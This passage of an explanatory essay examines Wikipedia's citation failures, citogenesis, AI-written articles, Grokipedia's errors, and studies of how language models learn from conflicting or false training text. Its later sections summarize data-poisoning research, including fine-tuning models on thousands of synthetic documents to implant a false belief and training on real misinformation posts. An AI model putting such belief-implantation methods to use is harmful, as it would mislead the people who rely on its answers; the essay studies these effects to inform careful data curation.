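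These ratings are judgments about reputation. Editors cite mistakes and retractions, but they don't count the false statements in a random sample of an outlet's articles. The outcome can also depend on who takes part, as Steinsson argued about the decisions that followed the *Daily Mail* vote. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months debating the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, and rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organizations objected. A developer who used the list to filter web pages would benefit from the editors' experience but also adopt any slant they share.

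The list is also short, with 356 web domains in September 2021. A site's absence shows only that editors hadn't argued about it often enough for it to be listed.

### Three ways a reference can fail

A statement may have no citation, cite a weak source, or cite a good source that doesn't support it. A program can count the first two problems fairly easily, but someone has to read the source to find the third.

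Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, measured missing citations and weak sources in the English edition from 2010 to 2020. They followed 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most viewed ones through nearly 27 million revisions. They used a classifier to identify sentences that needed a citation, then counted how many lacked one. For weak sources, they counted citations to the 54 domains that editors had deprecated or blacklisted.

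The share of sentences missing a citation fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, to less than 40%. Citations to the 54 domains stayed below 1% throughout. After editors put a domain on the list, the median time a reference to it survived fell by more than two thirds.

Citation coverage is a poor guide to accuracy, though. Articles on mathematics and physics were among those missing the most citations, perhaps because they rely on formulas and derivations, while articles about society were missing the fewest. Yet Semnani and colleagues found the fewest suspected contradictions in mathematics. A filter that dropped poorly referenced text would remove a lot of good mathematics.

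The 1% figure for weak sources is a minimum, as Baigutanova and colleagues acknowledge, because the 54 domains are only a small part of the unreliable web. In their comparison, the share of articles citing at least one of the 54 fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in March 2022, while the share citing a site on an independent list of 791 misleading news sources stayed at 0.65%. Editors reduced citations to sources they had already identified, but there is little sign that they became better at spotting others.

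New unreliable sites now appear faster than editors can discuss them. The French technology publication *Next* has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites made up largely of AI-generated text. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. The method used for 2010 to 2020 would count one of these references as risky only if the site was already on the editors' list.

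#### Sources that don't support the sentence

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, looked for the third kind of failure in 1,485 English biographies. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to split sentences into atomic facts and judge whether the cited source supported each one. They checked only sentences citing freely accessible web pages, because neither the program nor most readers could open printed books and paywalled articles. The cited sources didn't support 26.5% of these facts.

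They also checked each article's opening section, which usually has few citations because it is supposed to summarize the rest. The rest of the article didn't support 19.3% of the facts in these openings. Many of the unsupported facts were dates and places of birth or death that appeared nowhere else in the article.

| Failure | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Sentences that needed a citation and had none | Less than 40% by 2020 |
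| Weak source | Citations to 54 deprecated or blacklisted domains | Less than 1%, 2010 to 2020 |
| Source doesn't support the claim | Facts that the cited web page didn't support | 26.5% in biographies |

A sentence counted as unsupported in the third figure may still be true. Editors often put one citation at the start or end of a paragraph, so the source for a sentence may be attached to another sentence. A sentence may also cite both a web page and a book, with the missing detail in the book. The judgments were also uncertain, because people who rated 160 facts for comparison agreed with one another only moderately, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with theirs to about the same degree.

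Most of the unsupported facts are probably true, given how few false statements other studies have found. Suppose that 3% of facts in these biographies are false and that every false one is also unsupported, which is the best case for a filter that removes unsupported facts. Of every 100 facts, the filter would remove 26.5, of which 3 are false and 23.5 are true, or about eight true facts for each false one. In practice it would do worse, because a source can contain the same mistake as the statement it supports.

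References that don't support the text can stay in an article for a long time because few people look at them. Baigutanova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 0.3% of visitors to a page click on a citation.

### How one mistake becomes two sources

Even when a reliable source does support a sentence, its author may have taken the information from Wikipedia. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. The release date of the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, shows how it happens:

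1. In 2009 someone added a wrong release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on the watch. The correct year is 1989.
2. In 2011 the BBC published an article that repeated the wrong year.
3. Wikipedia's editors generally treat the BBC as reliable, so the year 1991 now had a respectable published source.
4. People who wanted to correct the article confirmed 1989 with primary sources more than once, but the BBC article made the wrong year hard to remove.
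5. In 2019 KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, reported on the mix-up. Editors then restored 1989 and cited KSNV for it.

The wrong year stayed on Wikipedia for about ten years, and for most of that time it had better support under Wikipedia's rules than the right one. Wikipedia forbids citing publications that rely on it, but journalists who look up a date there rarely say so. Editors could enforce the rule only by comparing the BBC article's date with the Wikipedia article's revision history.

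Removing a false claim doesn't always end the cycle. In 2007 an editor added to the article on rabbits that people in northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". Another editor deleted the claim in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. By then authors were using the word in books. Unlike a wrong release year, a word can become correct if enough people use it.

Relying on books and newspapers wouldn't keep such claims out of a training corpus. In 2008 a student made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and put it in Wikipedia. The name later appeared in several British newspapers and in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge.

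#### Two confirmations that are really one

People reasonably trust a claim more when two sources agree on it, but this works only if the sources are independent. Suppose a curator thinks 1989 and 1991 equally likely, and that each source independently gives the right year 90% of the time and the other year 10% of the time. After one source gives 1991, the probability that 1991 is right is 90%. After two, it is

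0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 98.8%

If the second source copied the first, it adds no information, and twenty more copies wouldn't either. The probability stays at 90%, so the chance of a mistake is 10% instead of 1.2%, about eight times as high.

Usually nobody knows whether the second source is a copy. If one in five is, the probability becomes

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ [0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)] = 96.7%

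so even occasional copying nearly triples the chance of a mistake, from 1.2% to 3.3%.

Deduplication doesn't solve this problem, because the BBC article repeats the wrong year in its own words. To use agreement as evidence of truth, a developer would have to trace each claim to its origin and count sources that copied it from the same place as one source.

### AI-written text in Wikipedia

Citogenesis starts with a person adding a claim, but chatbots can now produce whole articles with references attached. In October 2026 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed Ellia Lebleu, a cofounder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has been finding and repairing such text since 2023. According to 林's (2026) report on the interview, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, volunteers still look for stock phrases but now also study editing histories and check whether citations support the claims.

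Some chatbots cite publications that don't exist, which an editor can discover with a quick search. It takes much longer to notice that an article misdescribes a real source. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once had AI-written passages that cited real German and French works with little connection to the claims, and the French one was about a different creature. Such references pass any automatic test of whether the source exists and is reputable.

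Translation can introduce the same problem. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays translators a monthly stipend and automates most of the work with language models. One draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. Lebleu checked the page, and it didn't support the text.

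Wiki Education is a nonprofit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia. Speakers quoted in its report *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) consider a poor match between claims and sources the typical weakness of AI text. Sage Ross, the nonprofit's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian, said that every student text a detector had flagged as AI-written failed the verifiability standard in at least one place.

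Wunsch's observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because human text often fails somewhere too. If 26.5% of cited facts are unsupported, as in the biographies that Walden and colleagues checked, and the failures are independent, the chance that a text with ten cited facts has at least one failure is

1 − 0.735¹⁰ = 95%

AI text may well be worse, but showing that would require someone to check human and AI text in the same way, without knowing which was which.

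#### How much there is

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, published an early estimate in 2024. They ran two detectors on newly created articles, having set each to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged more than 5% of the new English articles. If *s* is the share of AI-written articles that a detector catches, a flag rate of 5% implies that the true share is

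(0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (*s* − 0.01)

which is 4% if the detector catches everything and 8% if it catches half. The share it catches is unknown, so such a figure is best read as a minimum.

Later estimates are higher, at about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. The estimates may have fallen because fewer people were submitting AI text or because newer models' text had become harder to recognize. Many of the drafts counted never become articles.

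Even at 20% of new articles, AI-written articles would be a small part of a Wikipedia snapshot. If the English edition gained 200,000 articles in a year, 40,000 would be AI-written, or 0.6% of about seven million. That leaves out AI text that people paste into existing articles, and the share grows every year that the practice continues. AI text would also be concentrated in new articles on obscure subjects, where few editors are likely to check it.

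#### Rules and detectors

English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline bans using language models to write or rewrite articles. It makes exceptions for simple copyediting and, under a separate guideline, for translation from other language editions. A person must still review the result.

Enforcement depends on recognizing chatbot text. People sometimes write in the style that volunteers associate with chatbots, and rewording, unusual formatting or an unfamiliar model can mislead a detector. Administrators therefore don't accept a detector's score, however high, as grounds for deleting an article without discussion. 林 explains that they look for clearer signs, such as a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, or references to works that don't exist. These rules protect innocent editors, but they also let an article with no obvious traces stay until somebody checks its claims.

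Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text copied from ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots. The editor relies on information that some programs attach to copied text, so it misses text without that information. People can dismiss the warning and keep what they pasted.

The best AI-text detectors may raise fewer false alarms than many people fear. Wiki Education ran one called Pangram on years of old student work, and it flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. That test doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Some later flags unexpectedly came from AI text that was already in the Wikipedia articles the students were editing.

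### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without editors

In Grokipedia, a model does nearly all the writing and checking. Vlahos and colleagues compared its political slant with Wikipedia's, as did Koch and Posztos. Grokipedia's accuracy is harder to measure, but in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) checked its articles about himself. Bill Adair is a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University.

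Grokipedia had two articles on Adair. One merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002, and it had too many errors to count. The other was about the right person but had 32 errors in 5,600 words. Seven of the errors seemed to be details Grok had invented, such as an award Adair never won. Both articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Wikipedia's article on Adair had 700 words and no errors.

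At the rough figure of four words per fact, Grokipedia's error rate in the second article was

32 × 4 ÷ 5,600 = 2.3%

At that rate, Wikipedia's shorter article would have about four errors on average, and only about a 2% chance of having none. The true gap is probably wider, because Grok's article is repetitive (it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times) and so contains fewer separate facts than its length suggests. But one person's biography can't establish an error rate for either encyclopedia.

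Adair also liked that Grokipedia can add details and context that Wikipedia lacks. Wikipedia's article emphasized trivial events and had no criticism of his work. But Grokipedia gathers this material from assorted websites, and earlier investigations that Adair mentions found that it relies on sources with low credibility. Grokipedia also stopped updating in the spring of 2026 and resumed only in late September.

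Wikipedia and Grokipedia are far from independent. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, as their license allows, and then added to them from elsewhere. If both encyclopedias give the same date, that is often one source counted twice. A disagreement may mean that Grokipedia has an old version of a statement that Wikipedia's editors have since corrected. Wikipedia has deprecated Grokipedia as a source, which should at least keep Wikipedia's own errors from returning to it with a Grokipedia citation.

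### When the format stops being evidence

A neutral tone and a full set of references used to be decent evidence that somebody had worked on a text. Ross pointed out at the Wiki Education event that people who wanted to promote a product on Wikipedia once had to learn to write like an encyclopedia, and now a chatbot writes that way for them. Grokipedia's articles look like Wikipedia's, though no person checked them before publication.

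This weakens any quality filter that favors web pages resembling Wikipedia or the sources it cites. Such a filter made some sense when few people could write in that style without knowing the subject. Now it can admit a confident AI-written page because of its style, just as it admits a careful human-written one. Language models' own bias toward formal text makes this worse.

Curators of Wikipedia text can do better by using its revision history. A sentence that was already in an article before ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, almost certainly didn't come from a chatbot. It can still be false, as the watch's release year was for a decade. But developers could use older sentences without checking them for AI text, and save detectors and source checks for newer ones.

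Using an old snapshot has a similar effect but misses later corrections. The snapshot used for *Olmo 3* dates from only four months after ChatGPT's launch, so it should contain very little chatbot writing.

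## How a model learns when its sources disagree

Choosing older sentences with good references reduces the errors in a training corpus but leaves many contradictions, both within Wikipedia and between Wikipedia and the other web pages in the corpus. The model trains on every version during pretraining. Which one it later repeats depends first on the loss, and then on preferences it picks up from the rest of its training text.

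### What the loss rewards

Take the Casio F-91W, the watch whose release year Wikipedia had wrong for a decade. Suppose that a share *q* of the passages about it give the year as 1989 and the rest give it as 1991, and that nothing else distinguishes the two groups. If a model gives 1989 the probability *p* and 1991 the remainder, its average loss is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

A model's training loss is lowest when it gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the text, whether or not the answer is true. This is known as frequency matching.

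If 5 of 25 passages have the right year, the average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives that year a probability of 20%. A model that gave it 90% would have a loss of 1.86, so more training on the same passages would push it toward the wrong year. The calculation is the same whether the 20 wrong passages are 20 different pages or four pages that the developer repeats five times.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities. If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, the user gets the right year one time in five, but if it always takes the most probable answer, the user never gets the right year. This second method helps when the truth has a majority, because even a 60% share produces the right year every time.

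In practice, the conflicting passages usually differ in other ways too. If newspapers give 1991 and collectors' forums give 1989, a model can lower its loss by predicting 1991 in text that reads like a newspaper and 1989 in text that reads like a forum. A user's question may resemble neither, and the loss on those passages doesn't determine which year the model favors in its answer.

Chatbots' answers can also differ greatly from what word frequencies would predict. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models in 96 categories. The top answer in each category had an average share of 63%, whereas picking words in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text would have produced an average of 12%. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables, while "carrot" made up 92%. Word frequency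 is a poor guide to how often people name something as a typical vegetable, and deployed models have also had further training after pretraining. The result is compatible with frequency matching in pretraining, but it is a good reason not to predict a chatbot's answers from word counts alone.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how models learn from conflicting sources. The researchers gave 32 models, without access to any documents, 1,094 questions to which web pages give two different answers, each supported by an authoritative source. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27, the day of her baptism. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one to 45.3%.

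Models more often left out one answer when the number of pages supporting each was very unequal. When more pages supported the less common answer, models more often gave both. These results fit a model that learns from frequencies, but they are only correlations. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Pan and colleagues counted pages in one public web corpus. The benchmark also measures completeness rather than truth, so a model that gives only August 26 gets partial credit even though that answer is correct.

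### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) held frequency constant to test whether anything else matters. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. Krestnikov trained small models on this text from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

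In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type, so the errors were coherent.

For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced, 12 on average for the random errors, and calculated

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

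Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that matched their frequencies would score 50% no matter how many possible errors were on the list.

| Parameters | Random errors: share for the correct solution | Random errors: pairwise test | Coherent errors: share for the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
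| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than if it had matched their frequency. On a second corpus, built differently, the figure was 59.4%. When the errors were coherent, correct solutions had no advantage at any model size. The last column covers only solutions of equal length, because the coherent errors were slightly shorter than the correct solutions and shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

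The low shares in the second column don't mean that the smallest models favored errors. Even after training on error-free solutions to similar problems, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave more than a third of the probability to wrong solutions. A model this weak could slightly prefer correct solutions without the measure detecting it.

#### Why the usual test overstates the preference

Most earlier experiments compared the correct answer with a single wrong one and counted how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability. The third column shows the results of this pairwise test, in which even the smallest model seems to favor the correct answer.

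Pairwise comparisons can be misleading here because each problem has one correct solution but many possible errors. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over 12 possible errors because it hasn't memorized which one appeared in the text. Each error then gets about 4%, so the correct solution is 12 times as likely as any one of them. The model would pass every pairwise comparison even though it gives the correct solution and the errors equal total probability.

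At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score was 37.4 points above chance, while the share was only 9.0 points above chance. The pairwise test therefore overstated the preference about fourfold.

Krestnikov used this test in the first version of the paper to argue that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is. The main evidence was that adding a second false rule raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%. But the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the errors between two rules. Giving the same false rule a longer table of constants did not raise the share either. In the revised version, Krestnikov withdrew this claim, along with the claims that coherent errors do worse than chance and that models of every size prefer correct solutions to random errors. The "compression" in the title now refers only to the idea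 that motivated the work.

However, the splitting helps a user who gets the most probable answer. If two passages give the right date and three others each give a different wrong date, the right date has 40% of the probability and each wrong one has 20%, so the model answers correctly even though most of the passages are wrong. Krestnikov's models showed something similar when they wrote out solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors.

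#### Which errors keep their place

Models gave more probability to correct solutions than to those following one coherent but false rule, which added a constant to the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. Correct solutions got 55.6% of the probability against this rule at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Coherence therefore doesn't guarantee that an error survives, although coherent errors did survive in all the main experiments. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

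Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, had similar results. The correct solutions' share was about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against coherent ones. Krestnikov also tried an intermediate case, in which the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared. A model can learn that pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. The models may have shifted toward the false system or just become less sure of the correct solution. When only the correct solution and the error that fit the pattern were compared, the 474-million-parameter models still gave the correct solution 65% of the probability.

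When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, models favored the error in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they favored it in 90%. Each problem had only one false version, so splitting among false versions can't distort these figures. Random errors had less effect, even in large numbers. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give it.

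#### The test on Wikipedia text

Krestnikov also ran the experiment on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names either at random or consistently (for example, changing France to Japan wherever it appeared). On the pairwise test, models favored the original paragraph over the randomly altered version about 70% of the time and over the consistently altered version 46% to 49% of the time.

The 70% figure doesn't show whether the model had a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, and so many possible false versions that a model that only matched frequencies would have given the original the higher probability in nearly every comparison. The share measure couldn't settle the question either, because even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained on unaltered text gave the original only 5.6% of the probability.

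The result for consistent replacements is interpretable because each paragraph had only one false version. It suggests that training doesn't filter out a consistent falsehood in ordinary prose any better than in mathematics. But the false paragraphs were about 28 characters longer, and the test didn't correct for that. Wikipedia's editors also don't make changes like replacing every "France" with "Japan", so the experiment shows very little about how a model handles Wikipedia's actual errors.

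### Preferences for formal text and familiar sources

Krestnikov gave the correct and wrong solutions the same format, but on the web, conflicting claims come in different kinds of writing. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether this matters. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies with conflicting details, such as birth dates and universities. One set might read like newspaper articles and the other like novels. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on equal amounts of both sets. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small collection of text.

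The preference score is the share of test statements for which the model gave a higher probability to the first style's version, so 50% means no preference. Although this is a pairwise test, Krestnikov's objection does not apply because each side had only one version of every fact.

| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
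| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model slightly favored formal, correctly spelled text. It still favored newspapers over novels when the test statements were written like a novel, so that preference didn't come from the statements resembling newspaper prose. Scores for single details were less stable. For birth dates, the preference for newspapers over novels fell from 80.1% with plain test statements to 57.0% with novel-style ones. Three other models also favored newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%, and the preference grew with model size in one family.

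#### Agreement makes a source look reliable

Li and colleagues suspected that models favor formal text because it agrees more often with the rest of their training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and wrote biographies of invented people that each opened by naming one of the newspapers. For some people, additional biographies without a named source supported group A's version more often than group B's, for example by nine to one. For the others, the model had only one biography from each group and no evidence of which was right.

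When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, the model barely favored either group's version. As support for group A grew, the model increasingly favored A's version, even for people who had no other biography. So it had learned something about the source and applied it to new facts. It also learned a less obvious cue, whether the volume number of a single invented publication was above or below 1,000.

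Li and colleagues undid the preference for newspapers in the same way, by adding biographies that supported newspapers and novels equally. When the added biographies supported novels by nine to one, the model favored novels. The original preference may plausibly come from agreement with other text, although they didn't test this in pretraining.

A year earlier, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) had reported a similar result with GPT-3. Two invented sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions without a source, which matched TechNews for a set share of the 40. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's description 60% of the time when the unsourced descriptions had matched TechNews for half of the 40 chatbots, 92% when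 they had matched for three quarters, and 98% to 100% when they had matched for nine tenths or more.

A model that gave TechNews's version a probability of 75% and always answered with the most probable version would follow TechNews every time, so the jump to 92% needn't mean that the model relied on TechNews more than its record justified. The test also required the model only to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried a version in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

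*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found that such a preference can also change how much a model learns from new text. The model first trained on statements tagged with random strings of letters. Statements with one tag agreed with the rest of the data, and statements with another contradicted it. The model then trained on new statements with either tag, which nothing else in the data confirmed or contradicted. When later asked questions, it was more likely to treat the new statements as true if they had the reliable tag. The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On some questions, the model relied more on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and this remains unexplained.

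In all three experiments, the model could judge a source's reliability only by its agreement with other text. This is sensible when the other text is independent. But pages that copy Wikipedia agree with it even where it is wrong, so they could make a model treat Wikipedia as more reliable than it is.

### Replacing facts that a model already has

A model late in pretraining has already learned many facts, which might protect it against false versions of them. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested this by continuing to train Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-known facts. Some statements were true, and others gave a plausible wrong answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for what hockey players hit.

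| False share of the new statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Between a quarter and a third of the answers typically matched neither version. If 30% matched neither, whatever the share of false statements, the false version made up about 10% of the clear answers when a tenth of the statements were false, and about 43% when half were. That is close to frequency matching, even though the models had learned the right answers in pretraining. Earlier knowledge seems to have held up better when nearly all the new statements were false. The models usually switched to a false answer suddenly, after a long period in which their preference hardly changed.

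The new training text contained only these facts, so it was far more concentrated than any real corpus. The experiment shows that a model can lose a well-established fact, but it can't show how many false statements that would take in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

#### From an answer to its consequences

A model may give a false answer without using it in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. For comparison, they trained the same models on true statements in the same positions and quantities.

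When asked directly, the models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In a guessing game, a fixed program listed eight cities, asked the model seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four, and picked the city that best fit the answers. Training on the false capital raised the share of games that ended with it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

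The game also produced other errors. One model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, chose the right capital in 61.7% of games, down from 88.1%, and the false capital accounted for less than half of that drop. The program apparently received some answers that fit the true capital and some that fit the false one, and together they pointed to a third city. Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices. Asking a model for a date therefore doesn't fully test whether a false date in its training data did harm.

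In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reported deeper effects after fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents, which included news articles and textbooks, described a world in which the claim was true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in recipes and in code for an oven, and usually defended its false claims when a second model argued against them.

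Plausible falsehoods, such as invented recent events or false technical claims, mostly held up under questioning, but claims that contradict basic knowledge, like a false law of gravity, were much easier to dislodge.

These two results are compatible because the training texts were so different. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short statements, while Slocum and colleagues used varied synthetic documents that also covered a claim's background and consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was an important reason for the deeper effect. A wrong date in one Wikipedia table resembles the short statements, while a false account that runs through many articles, as in the Croatian edition during its capture, is closer to the synthetic documents.

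#### A false story without the false number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offenses, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the new training text, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model wrote that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. The model often made the claim without the inflated number. Misleading wording about arrests led it to make the claim even when the training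 passages had the right number, 24.

Correcting the numbers in a slanted article may therefore leave its misleading account in place. The experiment covers only one story and one model, and its three training runs varied a lot, from 2 to 8 arson claims in 12 answers.

### What happens inside the model

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for the point inside a model where a conflict appears. They continued training GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia-style biographies of invented people. A thousand people had one biography each, and another thousand had two that disagreed about a single detail, such as where the person studied.

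A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped after any given layer. Pham and colleagues compared this model with a second one trained without the conflicting biographies. Both models' uncertainty about the answer fell steadily until about layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling toward 0 in the second model but rose toward 1 in the model trained with the conflicting biographies. If the unit is bits, 1 is the uncertainty of an even split between two answers, which is what frequency matching predicts.

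The researchers could sometimes change which answer a model gave by replacing one layer's activity, but this worked less often on conflicts based on real facts than on invented ones. In OPT, another of the four models, the best intervention succeeded on 67% of invented conflicts and 30% of real ones. This is a reason to be cautious about all the experiments with invented people, because real facts come with years of related text.

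#### How a model comes to separate true from false

Researchers have also found that the internal activity of language models often differs systematically between true and false statements. In many models, a single direction in this activity separates "Paris is the capital of France" from "Rome is the capital of France", and the same direction separates true from false statements on other subjects. This might seem to give a model a way to tell true from false that frequent repetition of a falsehood can't override.

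Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose an origin that needs no such sense. If false statements tend to appear together, a model that recognizes one can predict the next statement better by expecting it to be false too. They built a small model to test the idea. Each training example contained two facts, which were either both correct or both random. The possible reduction in loss on the second fact, in bits, is

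−*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

where *r* is the share of correct examples. When half the examples are correct, recognizing a false one saves a full bit. When 99% are correct, it saves only 0.08 bits on average.

The model still learned to distinguish true from false at 99%, but slowly. It memorized the correct facts within the first 1,000 training batches, while the direction that separates true from false appeared only after about 7,500. The model then became less confident about the second fact whenever the first was wrong. Llama 3, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, showed a similar effect. Its probability of giving the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower when two false sentences preceded a question than when two true ones did.

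The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used articles in which people had labeled events as having certainly happened or certainly not happened. They found two events labeled as certainly not having happened in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event in an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would also get this label, so the labels don't measure whether an article contains false statements.

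In the experiment, "true" means the answer that is frequent in the training data, so the direction would classify a false statement as true if most sources repeated it. The direction can help a model recognize text that contradicts what the model has learned, but it can't help detect errors in what the model has learned.

### Which of Wikipedia's errors other text can outvote

No one has run these experiments by pretraining a large model on data containing real Wikipedia errors. The evidence comes from small models trained from scratch and from additional training on a few chosen facts, so any conclusions about Wikipedia are inferences.

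Scattered errors on well-covered subjects should do the least harm. One Wikipedia table wrongly dated the duchy of Châtellerault to 1492, while other pages give 1515. If four passages give the right date and one gives the wrong one, a model that matches those frequencies assigns 1515 a probability of 80%, and it answers correctly if it picks the most probable date. Errors that differ from one another should do even less harm, because they split the remaining probability among several wrong answers.

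The extra nine points that Krestnikov measured for correct mathematics may not carry over to encyclopedic facts. A correct solution follows from rules that apply to thousands of other problems, so a model can learn those rules and reuse them. But nobody can use the dates of other duchies to work out when a king created a particular one. Some facts in an encyclopedia do constrain each other, like the architect Lúcio Costa's birth date and his age in 1936, and a model might benefit from correct data in those cases. Most names and dates are arbitrary, though, so a model can learn the false version as easily as the true one.

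An error in Wikipedia also has two advantages over a correct statement on a forum. It is written in the formal style that Li and colleagues' models favored, and the sentences around it are mostly true. If a model partly uses the surrounding sentences to assess a statement, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggest, it will treat an isolated error in a good article as more credible than the same error in a hoax.

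The rest of the training data can't outweigh a myth or slant that it also repeats. Each new page that gave the wrong year for the Casio watch increased the share of pages with that error, and the false claim about the Warsaw camp appeared in several Wikipedia articles.

When an error appears only once, no other source competes with it. Magnus planted the claim that Bertrand Russell had published poems as Christian Bellows, and no biography of Russell would deny it, because nobody had thought of it before. The false answer therefore makes up 100% of the answers in the data to a question about Russell's pseudonym. It may still do little damage, because the model might not remember a sentence from a handful of passes, but if it does remember an answer, it will be the false one. The experiments on false facts used far more repetition, up to 1,000 statements per fact or 40,000 documents per claim.

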